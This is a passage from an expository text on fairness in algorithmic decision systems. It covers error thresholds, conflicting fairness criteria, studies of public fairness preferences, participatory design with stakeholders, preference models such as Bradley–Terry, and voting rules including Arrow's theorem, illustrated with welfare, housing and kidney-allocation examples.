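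Gilbert and other colleagues later proposed reward reports, documents that record what a learning system is optimising and why, and that its operators keep updating after launch. A description of the training data or of accuracy at launch would miss effects that build up through use. For a learning ramp meter, part of such a report might read:

| Entry | What the operator might write |
|---|---|
| Goal | Least total delay, counted in people instead of vehicles |
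| Limit | No wait above four minutes; the council set this and only the council can change it |
| Not measured | Trips that people cancel, and traffic that moves to side streets |
| Expected response | Some short trips will move outside peak hours |
| Reason to reopen the design | Use of any ramp falls by 10 per cent in three months |
| Changes since launch | Date, old formula, new formula, who approved it |

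The fifth entry is most likely to reveal the problem at the small ramp. But use could also fall because a local employer has closed, and the road sensors don't record why people stop using the ramp. The operator would have to ask people who live near the ramp, including those who no longer use it.

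## Choosing which errors to accept and how to test the system

A ramp meter that holds one car too long can release the next one sooner, but a welfare office can't undo its investigation of an honest claimant. The office therefore has to decide in advance how likely an error in a claim must be for it to investigate.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a claim contains an error. If an investigator checks the claim, there is a 1 − *p* chance that she finds nothing wrong. That is a false positive, with a cost of c_FP. If nobody checks, there is a chance *p* that the office has missed an error, a false negative with a cost of c_FN. Checking therefore costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP on average, and leaving the claim alone costs *p* × c_FN. Checking is the cheaper choice when

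*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If missing a wrong claim is four times as bad as a needless check, the office should check claims whose probability of being wrong is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Counting a needless check as a loss of 1, a claim with a probability of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.7 if the office checks it and 1.2 if it doesn't. At 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 with a check and 0.4 without one, so the office should leave the claim alone. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. A program that flags everything above 0.5 treats both errors as equally bad, even if nobody intended that. The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so the office has to verify that about 30 per cent of claims with a score of 0.3 are wrong.

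The threshold depends on whose losses the office counts. Suppose it set the ratio of one to four by comparing an investigator's time with the money lost through a missed error. Claimants might point out that a needless investigation also causes them weeks of worry and perhaps a late payment. If the office values that harm at 5, the weight of a false positive rises from 1 to 6, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

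Narayanan notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that most research comparing decision policies avoids the question of how to weigh one kind of error against another. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, estimated that predictions could help judges cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people before trial, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. They left the choice between less crime and less jailing to judges and society. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson addressed the question by asking survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The method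 makes respondents consider both errors as things that could happen to them, though most probably have to imagine what jail is like.

Narayanan argues that budget limits are never truly fixed, even for an office that says its threshold depends on the 500 investigations it can afford and not on the relative harm of different errors. The office also pays for data and a model, and under some conditions a public body can do more good by spending that money on helping more people, even if it gets slightly worse at finding those in greatest need. The harm from an error also varies from person to person. A model may assign the same dropout risk to a student who is failing her courses and to one who is leaving to start a company, but missing the first does much more harm.

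### Fairness criteria that conflict

One threshold for everybody can still produce different errors in different groups. Three common criteria each require the groups to be equal in some respect:

- **Equal precision:** of the claims that the system flags, the same share in each group really are wrong.
- **Equal false positive rates:** of the claims that are correct, the system flags the same share in each group.
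- **Equal false negative rates:** of the claims that are wrong, the system misses the same share in each group.

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerned COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. But Narayanan notes that COMPAS satisfied other criteria, such as calibration across groups.

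A system usually can't meet all three criteria if the groups have different base rates, meaning that what it looks for is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose that 10 per cent of claims in group A are wrong and 20 per cent in group B, and that the system catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims in each group with a precision of 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
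| Wrong claims | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong claims missed | 20 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 80/900 = 8.9% | 160/800 = 20% |

Precision of 0.5 means one needless investigation for every wrong claim caught. Group B has twice as many wrong claims to catch, so it also has twice as many needless investigations, and they fall on a smaller number of honest people. In general, for a base rate *b*, precision *v* and detection rate *d* (the share of wrong claims caught),

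false positive rate = *d* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *d* and *v* are the same in both groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags a correct claim or never catches a wrong one. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this kind in 2017, as did Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, whose paper had circulated since 2016.

The office could lower group B's false positive rate to 8.9 per cent by flagging only 71 of its correct claims. With precision still at 0.5, it would then catch only 71 wrong claims in that group and miss 129 instead of 40. Or it could raise group A's rate to 20 per cent, which would put another 100 honest people under investigation without sparing anyone in group B. The office would make either change by setting a different threshold for each group. It might then investigate a claimant with a risk of 0.15 but not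 one with a risk of 0.25, and would have to justify this to the person it investigated.

Which criterion should take priority depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag triggers an investigation, unequal false positive rates matter most to honest claimants. If it triggers a letter about unclaimed benefits, unequal false negative rates matter more, because eligible people in one group miss out on help more often. Investigators may care most about equal precision, which means that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the claimant belongs to. The office should also use a random sample to check whether base rates really differ between groups, since its past choices of whom to investigate can create the appearance of a difference.

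*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) adds demographic parity to the conflicting criteria. The system in the example flags 16 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B, so it fails this test too. The primer also describes a hypothetical company that tells a judge it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. The judge should ask which criterion the proof used, since a competent opponent could probably prove that the algorithm violates another one.

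### Asking people which criterion they prefer

Since the choice between the criteria can't be settled mathematically, several research teams have asked members of the public to make it. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each test showed the race, sex and actual outcome of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program picked the next test that would best reveal which of four criteria the person was following, so 20 tests were enough.

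The program matched 80 per cent of participants in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario to demographic parity. Most of the others fitted none of the four criteria well. The researchers had expected people to care about false positives and false negatives in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

The study's design may have favoured demographic parity, because it is the only one of the four measures that people can judge without knowing the actual outcomes. When the researchers calculated all the measures for a smaller set of participants, 17 of 20 still followed demographic parity in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 did in the cancer scenario. Participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans overall, and the algorithms could not affect them personally. A separate question asked people to choose between the most accurate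 algorithm and one that was equally accurate for men and women. More people chose the most accurate one when lives were at stake than when the subject was flu.

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) held longer conversations and got a different result. They interviewed eight social work students, most of whom had worked in the field, and four parents for about 90 minutes each. Participants examined synthetic cases modelled on Allegheny County's data. For each of five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race, they said whether a fair algorithm should ignore it, flag equal shares of each group, or have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups (equalised odds). They supported equalised odds in 66.7 per cent of answers, equal shares in 43.3 per cent and ignoring the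 characteristic in 41.7 per cent.

The participants' reasons are more useful to a designer than the percentages. Only two of the twelve wanted the algorithm to ignore the child's age, and one social worker explained that a child too young to talk is at higher risk. Half wanted it to ignore race. One parent feared that including race would introduce systemic racism, while a social worker thought an algorithm needed data on a family's race to correct for racial bias. Many participants would also accept unequal accuracy between groups if making it equal lowered overall accuracy. But they answered each question separately, so they could support criteria that no system could meet at the same time. The researchers recruited the parents through parent groups and the researchers' own social media, not from families that the county had investigated.

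Newer studies conflict with both. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), none of 18 lay participants judging a credit-rating system put demographic parity first, and only one chose equalised odds. Seven preferred conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in such things as savings and employment. Six preferred counterfactual fairness, under which a person would get the same decision if she had belonged to another group. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) could choose from eight criteria or write their own. They picked equalised odds only ten times, and often switched criteria from one characteristic to the next.

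These results don't give designers a single public idea of fairness to copy, because the studies used different subjects and offered different options, and the interview studies were small. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) also objects to copying public views of fairness. Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but the paper argues that they assume people are good judges of fairness. A majority can be prejudiced, or can overlook the honest people whom a system flags.

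People may also be unable to state such preferences in general terms. Narayanan cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank values in the abstract and discover what they value only by choosing between particular policies. The welfare office could therefore ask claimants about the consequences of each criterion instead of naming the criteria. It might ask whether they would accept 129 missed errors in group B instead of 40 so that honest people in both groups face the same risk of a needless investigation.

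### What a field measures by default

Designers who don't choose a test usually end up using the one that is standard in their field. Machine-learning researchers compare models on shared benchmarks, so they can publish an increase in accuracy from 89 to 91 per cent, but they have no agreed score for making refusals easier to appeal. In 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues coded the values expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers. The papers mostly presented performance, generality, efficiency and novelty as merits, and rarely discussed social needs or possible harms. All of them appeared before 2020, so the study describes an earlier state of the field.

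Since then, much of the attention has moved to audits, which also have narrow defaults. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) found that audits mostly looked for measurable bias, relied on the judgment of machine-learning specialists, and gave little attention to values that are hard to quantify, such as people's ability to contest a decision. Narayanan describes the consequences in hiring, where vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product can identify good employees. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind her.

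A bias audit without a test of validity is weak evidence because a lottery can pass it. If the welfare office picked 20 per cent of claims at random, it would investigate 20 per cent of the honest people and miss 80 per cent of the wrong claims in both groups. The lottery would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, even though it uses no information about the claims.

### Criteria written with stakeholders

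Yurrita and colleagues propose a broader assessment that arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, tend to support each other, while opposite ones, such as privacy and explainability, tend to conflict. For each value, they give criteria and ways to show different stakeholders whether a system meets them, so that people other than engineers can argue about how to balance the values.

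In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) start from people's concerns instead of a list of values. Evaluators collect the concerns, turn each into a defined property, and work out what evidence would show it and whether they can get that evidence from the model alone or only by watching the system in use. In the paper's example, a rail operator is considering software that ranks job applicants. The question "Are employees over-relying on the tool?" becomes a measure of over-reliance, and a question about who bears new risks becomes a measure of fairness. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions. Three of its four questions concern the operator's own staff, and none is about whether an applicant can correct a mistake in her file.

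A welfare office that used this method with claimants might write criteria like these:

| What a claimant asks | What the office measures | Where it gets the evidence | What would stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you stop my money while you check? | Days without payment during an investigation | Trial with investigators | Anyone waits more than a week |
| Do you check honest people like me more often? | False positive rate in each group | Random sample of claims | A gap of more than 3 points |
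| Can I correct my record? | Time from complaint to correction | Trial with claimants | More than one in ten takes over two weeks |

The last column makes the criteria more than a list of good intentions, provided that the office agrees to it before seeing the results.

The nonprofit Kiva runs a website where people lend small sums, typically $25, to borrowers in 79 countries, and it uses software to recommend loans to lenders. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The employees worked through two tasks, choosing search results for a new lender and choosing loans to include in an email to an existing lender. For each task, they picked the three factors that mattered most to fairness and discussed how each factor would affect borrowers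 and lenders.

Many of their concerns were unrelated to how loans were distributed. One employee noted that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face probably attracts more money, which is unfair to borrowers without one. Another worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided which borrowers were most deserving. A third suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with stalls. The researchers turned such concerns into indicators, including features of the photographs, the share of lenders who search for themselves instead of following recommendations, and lenders' risk compared with the benefit to borrowers. They plan to put the indicators on a dashboard for Kiva's staff.

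The researchers acknowledge that no lenders or borrowers took part. They say privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that language, distance and ethical concerns made it hard to involve borrowers. The absence of both groups could affect what Kiva measures. One of the most popular indicators was lender conversion, or how many lenders return to lend again, which some employees defended because repeat lending means more money for borrowers. That may be true, but a borrower might care more about whether she has to show her face and tell her story to strangers to get a loan. The employees also found it hard to combine the indicators into one judgment, and one suggested setting some weights and adjusting them by experiment.

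### Can an algorithm be fair?

Narayanan thinks it is a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the officials, the rules and the people affected. In Kentucky, for example, a risk score for defendants increased releases more for white people than for Black people, even though the increases were similar within any one county. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which nobody could have learned from the score's error rates.

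Narayanan adds that equal treatment can still be unjust. Even if COMPAS had made the same errors for every race, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit. He sees the lack of any real chance to appeal as a root cause of the Dutch child benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021. He also doubts that scholars can determine how much inequality is acceptable. In 2016, white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the public should debate how much a company must do to make up for past injustice.

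In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli pair Narayanan's chapter with one by Margaret Mitchell, who is also sceptical. She considers fairness an important aim but argues that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair".

The American care programme that ranked patients by cost provides a better reply to Narayanan. Doctors there did little to correct the software's bias, so the choice of target had a large effect on who got care. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers kept the racial gap well below what the score alone would have produced. The statistics of a score seem to matter more the more closely people follow it. Narayanan's position is compatible with this. He accepts error rates as a diagnostic that can reveal a discriminatory system, but not as a constraint for designers to satisfy. He also credits public scrutiny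 of bias with some corrections, such as Amazon scrapping a tool that marked down women's CVs.

The welfare office can measure the score's error rates by checking a random sample of claims, and it can learn how investigators respond to the score by running a trial in which only some of them see it. If investigators followed up every flag in group B but only the most serious-looking ones in group A, honest people in group B would face more investigations even if the score's error rates were the same for both groups.

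## Turning people's judgments into a model

The welfare office could ask claimants which mistakes they would accept, but software can't use the answers until somebody turns them into numbers or rules. Designers mostly ask in one of four ways. For the invented housing list, the questions might be:

| Method | A question for an applicant | What the designer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | How would you decide who gets the next flat? | Reasons, and goals that nobody had listed | The designer has to interpret the answers |
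| Rating | From 0 to 10, how much should waiting time count? | A quick number for every goal | People can rate everything highly, and one person's 7 may be another's 5 |
| Written rule | How many points should a year of waiting earn, and how many should a child? | A formula that the applicant can read and correct | A rule that sounds right may produce results she dislikes |
| Repeated choices | Which of these two households should get the flat? | Dozens of decisions from which a program can work out weights | The choices don't show her reasons |

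The analytic hierarchy process also uses pairs, but people compare goals in the abstract, whereas with repeated choices they compare two whole cases at a time.

### Fitting a model to one person's choices

The usual tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score *S*, here a weighted sum of the option's features. The further A's score is above B's, the more likely the person is to choose A:

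P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*S*_A − *S*_B)), where *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

The difference between the scores therefore equals the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks A.

Suppose an applicant called Rosa answers 40 questions, each asking her to choose between two households. In 20 of them, the only difference is that one household has waited four years longer, and she picks that household 16 times. Her odds of picking it are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the four years gives each year of waiting a weight of 0.347. In the other 20, one household has a child and the other has none. She picks the one with the child 15 times, so a child has a weight of ln(15/5), or 1.099. A child therefore counts about as much as 3.2 years of waiting.

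The model can now predict how Rosa would choose between two households she has never compared. Household A has two children, and household B has none but has waited five years longer. A's score is higher by 2 × 1.099 − 5 × 0.347 = 0.46, so the model predicts that Rosa would choose A about 61 per cent of the time.

In real surveys, the two cases usually differ in several ways, and a program searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. The size of the weights depends on how consistent the person is as well as on what she values. If Rosa had picked the longer-waiting household all 20 times, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, so programs need a way to limit such weights.

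### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. A dispatcher matches each donation with a recipient, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing a matching algorithm with people on each side of that trade-off.

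The sample was small, with 23 participants: three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donors. Only 15 completed all the individual sessions, and everyone but one was white. None of the people who eat the food took part. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for these clients.

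Participants built and checked their models in stages:

1. Each participant chose between 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients in an hour. The descriptions covered travel time, size, poverty, income, access to fresh food, and how much the recipient had received lately. A program fitted weights using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.
2. Those who continued wrote their own scoring rule and tried it on a few pairs. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model.
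3. Participants answered 50 new questions, which the researchers used to test both models. They showed each person the two models as unlabelled graphs, went through the cases where the models disagreed, and asked which one better represented her beliefs.

Among the 14 people with full results, the fitted models matched 83 per cent of the new answers on average and the written rules matched 78 per cent. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for one recipient organisation to 56 per cent for one volunteer, which is little better than chance. Ten of the 15 participants chose the fitted model. One man kept his written rule even though it matched 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model matched 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

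How the researchers asked also affected what people seemed to value. One staff member prioritised poor areas when she wrote rules but travel time when she compared cases, which reminded her of daily operations. A volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, but decided when she wrote her rule that size shouldn't matter.

For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and higher ranks earn more points. All but one participant thought that the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. When each group's share was divided among its members, one employee's vote was worth about five recipient organisations' votes. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients and makes the final choice.

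The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
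| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Some of this improvement didn't require anyone's judgment, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, more equal than the algorithm's. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' weights mattered, because random choices would not have produced it. *WeBuildAI* (2019) doesn't compare the algorithm with one designed by the staff alone, so it can't show how much the other groups added. The simulation also included only some of the limits that dispatchers work under, such as opening hours.

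Every participant said the charity's openness made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Staff discovered that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about travel time. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access. The praise came from people who had volunteered for the study and were speaking to the researchers who had built the system with them. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to trust the researchers.

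### From hypothetical dilemmas to policy

The Moral Machine, an online game from MIT, collected judgments from a very large number of people, who each spent a few minutes playing. Players chose whether a self-driving car that could not avoid a crash should swerve or stay on course, which determined who was hit. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, such as whether the potential victims were people or pets. MIT News reports nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, of which 130 supplied at least 100 responses. Most players preferred to spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers. Other researchers have used the data to train models of individual and group judgments.

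The main objection is that these answers are hard to turn into a working system, a problem Lee and colleagues note with hypothetical dilemmas in general. Players know exactly who will die in each case, but a real car, like the one approaching the hidden crossing, has only probabilities and must determine how much to slow down. Answers from more players would still not include a judgment about how much it should slow down.

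Kidney exchange is a more realistic case. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors, and an algorithm decides which swaps to make. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, and used the resulting weights to break ties. Because the weights only break ties, they can't override the algorithm's other aims, but they still decide who gets a kidney when there is a tie. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), who include three of Freedman's co-authors, object to basing such policies on surveys that ask each question only once, because people might answer differently a week later.

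### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but only 19 and 52, respectively, answered enough questions to be included.

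In the larger study, people gave their usual answer to the easy repeated questions more than 99 per cent of the time, and to the hard ones 86 to 88 per cent. Somebody who tossed a coin for all 20 repetitions would match their own usual answer about 59 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. In one hard question, patient A would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative, while patient B would gain twenty years, had waited three and supported nobody. People chose patient A in 52.9 per cent of all responses, a lead too small to trust given how often they changed their answers.

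Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the switching. On that question, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They switched more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for designers, who learn the most about someone's weights from these close choices.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. For a simulated person who followed a fixed rule, the figure was 89 per cent. Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 89 to 80 as evidence that people changed how they decided, but they may have changed less than this suggests. The simulated person never wavered, whereas under a Bradley–Terry model even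 someone with fixed weights sometimes wavers on close calls, as Rosa did. The researchers also used all of a person's sessions to build the models for comparing different people, but only one session for each model in the same-person comparison. This difference understates how much more closely people's decisions match their own than other people's.

Interviews suggest that some of the changes are real. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgments. One participant first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Similarly, a developer interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) described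 stakeholders who at first wanted resources close to home but began to consider poverty and income as they compared cases. People seem to have firm views about easy cases but to work out their views on hard ones as they answer, so their first answers may be the least considered.

The interviews reveal a separate problem with the weighted sum. Ten of the 20 participants used cut-offs or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. If Rosa thinks this way about children, household A's second child adds nothing, and the chance that she chooses A falls from 61 to 35 per cent. Others counted dependents only if they were young, or looked at a less important feature only when the patients were close on the main one.

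More flexible models can represent such rules, but they need more answers. Lee and colleagues tried curves, decision trees and a neural network, but a weighted sum worked best with the few answers they had. A designer may therefore have to use a model that predicts Rosa's choices fairly well but misdescribes her reasons.

Newer work suggests ways to handle both problems. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats six kidney questions twice within each session and also across sessions. Someone who gives two different answers in one session is probably wavering, while someone who switches in the third session and keeps to the new answer may have changed her mind. Designers can average over wavering, but when someone's view has changed, they should use the new one. Keswani and colleagues recommend modelling each person separately, and suggest that discussion may help people reach views that represent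 them better. Boerstler and colleagues propose modelling indecision explicitly, and add that the patients still care who is chosen even if a participant is indifferent between them. The city could let applicants answer "I can't choose", and draw lots between households when most applicants give that answer.

### Options that somebody else has chosen

Even when people's answers are perfectly stable, they are limited by what they were asked. In 2011, San Francisco's school district introduced a system that let families rank any of its 72 elementary schools and used those rankings to match children to schools. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and fairer access, but the system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign it.

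In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and studied the district's documents to find out why. Researching schools took a lot of time, and parents relied on their social circles for advice. White, better-off parents said that their peers favoured the same few schools. Families without a car could not use distant schools that had no bus route. An advisory council of African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which parents could not express by ranking the existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

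The objection also applies to choices between pairs. Rosa can choose which of two households should get a flat, but she can't say that the city should build more flats. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can work when participants have roughly equal power, and they cite the food charity as a case where it can build trust. For schools, they suggest letting families weigh features such as distance or language programmes, comment on the system's settings, and discuss together what the system should achieve.

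Designers can also ask people to judge whole policies. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) had online workers compare policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, based on British data. They tested whether questions picked by an algorithm reveal more about people's preferences than random questions do. Comparing whole policies shows people the consequences, though the researchers still decide which policies people can compare.

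### Letting people choose the objective

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), analyse what happens when people can influence the objective function itself. In the standard approach, people report how much they would benefit from each item, and the designer maximises the total. In the participatory approach, they also report how much they dislike inequality. For two people, each person's own objective is

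benefit − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far she is ahead),

and the designer maximises the sum of these objectives. The loss is the fall in total benefit. The gain is the rise in the sum of people's own objectives.

Suppose a city has 100 hours of home care to divide between Omar, who gets 1 unit of benefit per hour, and Lena, who gets less. The standard approach gives Omar everything. If α and β are 0.2 for both of them, the participatory approach maximises total benefit minus 0.4 times the gap between them:

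| Lena's benefit per hour | Hours for Lena | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 34.7 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Lena benefits almost as much as Omar, sharing reduces the total benefit only slightly and removes a large gap. Here, the gain from reducing inequality exceeds the loss in total benefit whenever her benefit is above two-thirds of his. If her benefit is 0.4, the loss would outweigh their dislike of the inequality, so nothing changes. Shirali and colleagues prove that the gain can exceed the loss by any factor when people value items similarly. They also show that the fraction of total benefit lost grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people take part.

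These results support participation less than they seem to, because the new allocation is by definition the one that scores best on people's own objectives, so the gain can never be negative. The analysis is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that people can put a number on their dislike of inequality, which may be no more stable than their choices between kidney patients.

One person can also lose heavily. In the first row of the table, Omar's care falls from 100 hours to 47. With *n* people, the worst-hit person's benefit can fall to almost 1/*n* of what it was. This can happen without Omar's agreement. The allocation would be the same if he hardly minded inequality and Lena minded being behind twice as much. Lena therefore also has a reason to exaggerate how much she minds.

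## Combining judgments that conflict

Even if Omar and Lena both answered honestly, a designer would still need a rule for combining their answers. Different rules can produce different winners from the same answers, so choosing a rule is a value judgment.

Suppose the invented city asks 100 applicants to rank three ways of giving out flats. Option X goes by waiting time, Y by danger and Z by lottery. The 55 who have waited longest rank them X, Y, Z. The 45 who applied recently rank them Y, Z, X. Majority rule picks X, because 55 people put it first. A Borda count gives each person's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0, and it picks Y:

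- X: 55 × 2 = 110
- Y: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
- Z: 45 × 1 = 45

Majority rule follows the preference of more than half the panel, who would choose X over either alternative. The Borda count uses everyone's whole ranking, so it matters that 45 people put X last and nobody put Y last. If the city sees the rankings before it chooses the rule, it can pick the rule that produces the winner it wants.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

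Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He asked for three properties:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two.
- There is nobody whose preferences the group always follows.

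No rule has all three properties. The Borda count lacks the second. If the city drops the lottery, X beats Y by 55 points to 45, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Majority votes between pairs of options have the second property but may not produce a ranking. If a third of the panel ranks the options X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X and the rest Z, X, Y, then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

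The theorem implies that every rule fails for some set of rankings, but not necessarily for the city's. For instance, majority cycles can't arise if the options lie along a line, such as thresholds from low to high, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Arrow's result also doesn't cover rules that draw lots or use ratings of how much people care. But ratings again raise the problem of comparing one person's 7 with another's.

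### Five rules and ten wheelchair users

Suppose a second panel rates the options from 0 to 10. This time, Z means paying to adapt flats for wheelchair users, which leaves fewer flats overall:

| | People | X: waiting time | Y: danger | Z: adapted flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-waiting applicants | 55 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Families in danger | 35 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Wheelchair users | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

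Five common rules pick three different winners:

| Rule | Winner | How it can fail a minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | X, with 55 first choices | The same people can lose every vote |
| Highest average rating | Y, with 6.8 against 6.3 for X | Many mild preferences outweigh a few severe losses |
| Borda count | Y, with 125 points against 120 for X | A desperate need counts for no more than a mild preference |
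| Best result for the worst-off | Z, whose lowest rating is 4 | Only the lowest rating counts, so one person can override a group |
| Equal weight for each group | Z, with 6.3 against 5.3 for Y | It protects only groups that somebody has recognised |

Both rules that pick Z are fragile. If the city counts wheelchair users and families in danger as a single group, equal weighting picks Y, which the wheelchair users rated 0. If one long-waiting applicant changes her rating of Z from 5 to 0, the worst-off rule picks X. Equal weighting also gives each wheelchair user 5.5 times as much influence as each long-waiting applicant, and the city would have to justify that to those 55 applicants. The city could also mix rules, as the Pittsburgh food charity did by using a Borda count with a different weight for each group.

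*A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei) proposes software that tries several such rules on past cases, scores each rule on measures the user picks, and recommends the one with the best total. This shows the city what each rule would do, but whoever picks and weights the measures still largely determines which rule the software recommends. The framework also assumes that people report their preferences honestly.

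### Averaging and majority tyranny

Designers can average the weights in each person's model instead of averaging people's ratings. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) built a combined model from the choices that 1,303,778 players made in the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this averaging does to a minority. They assumed two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and counted how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

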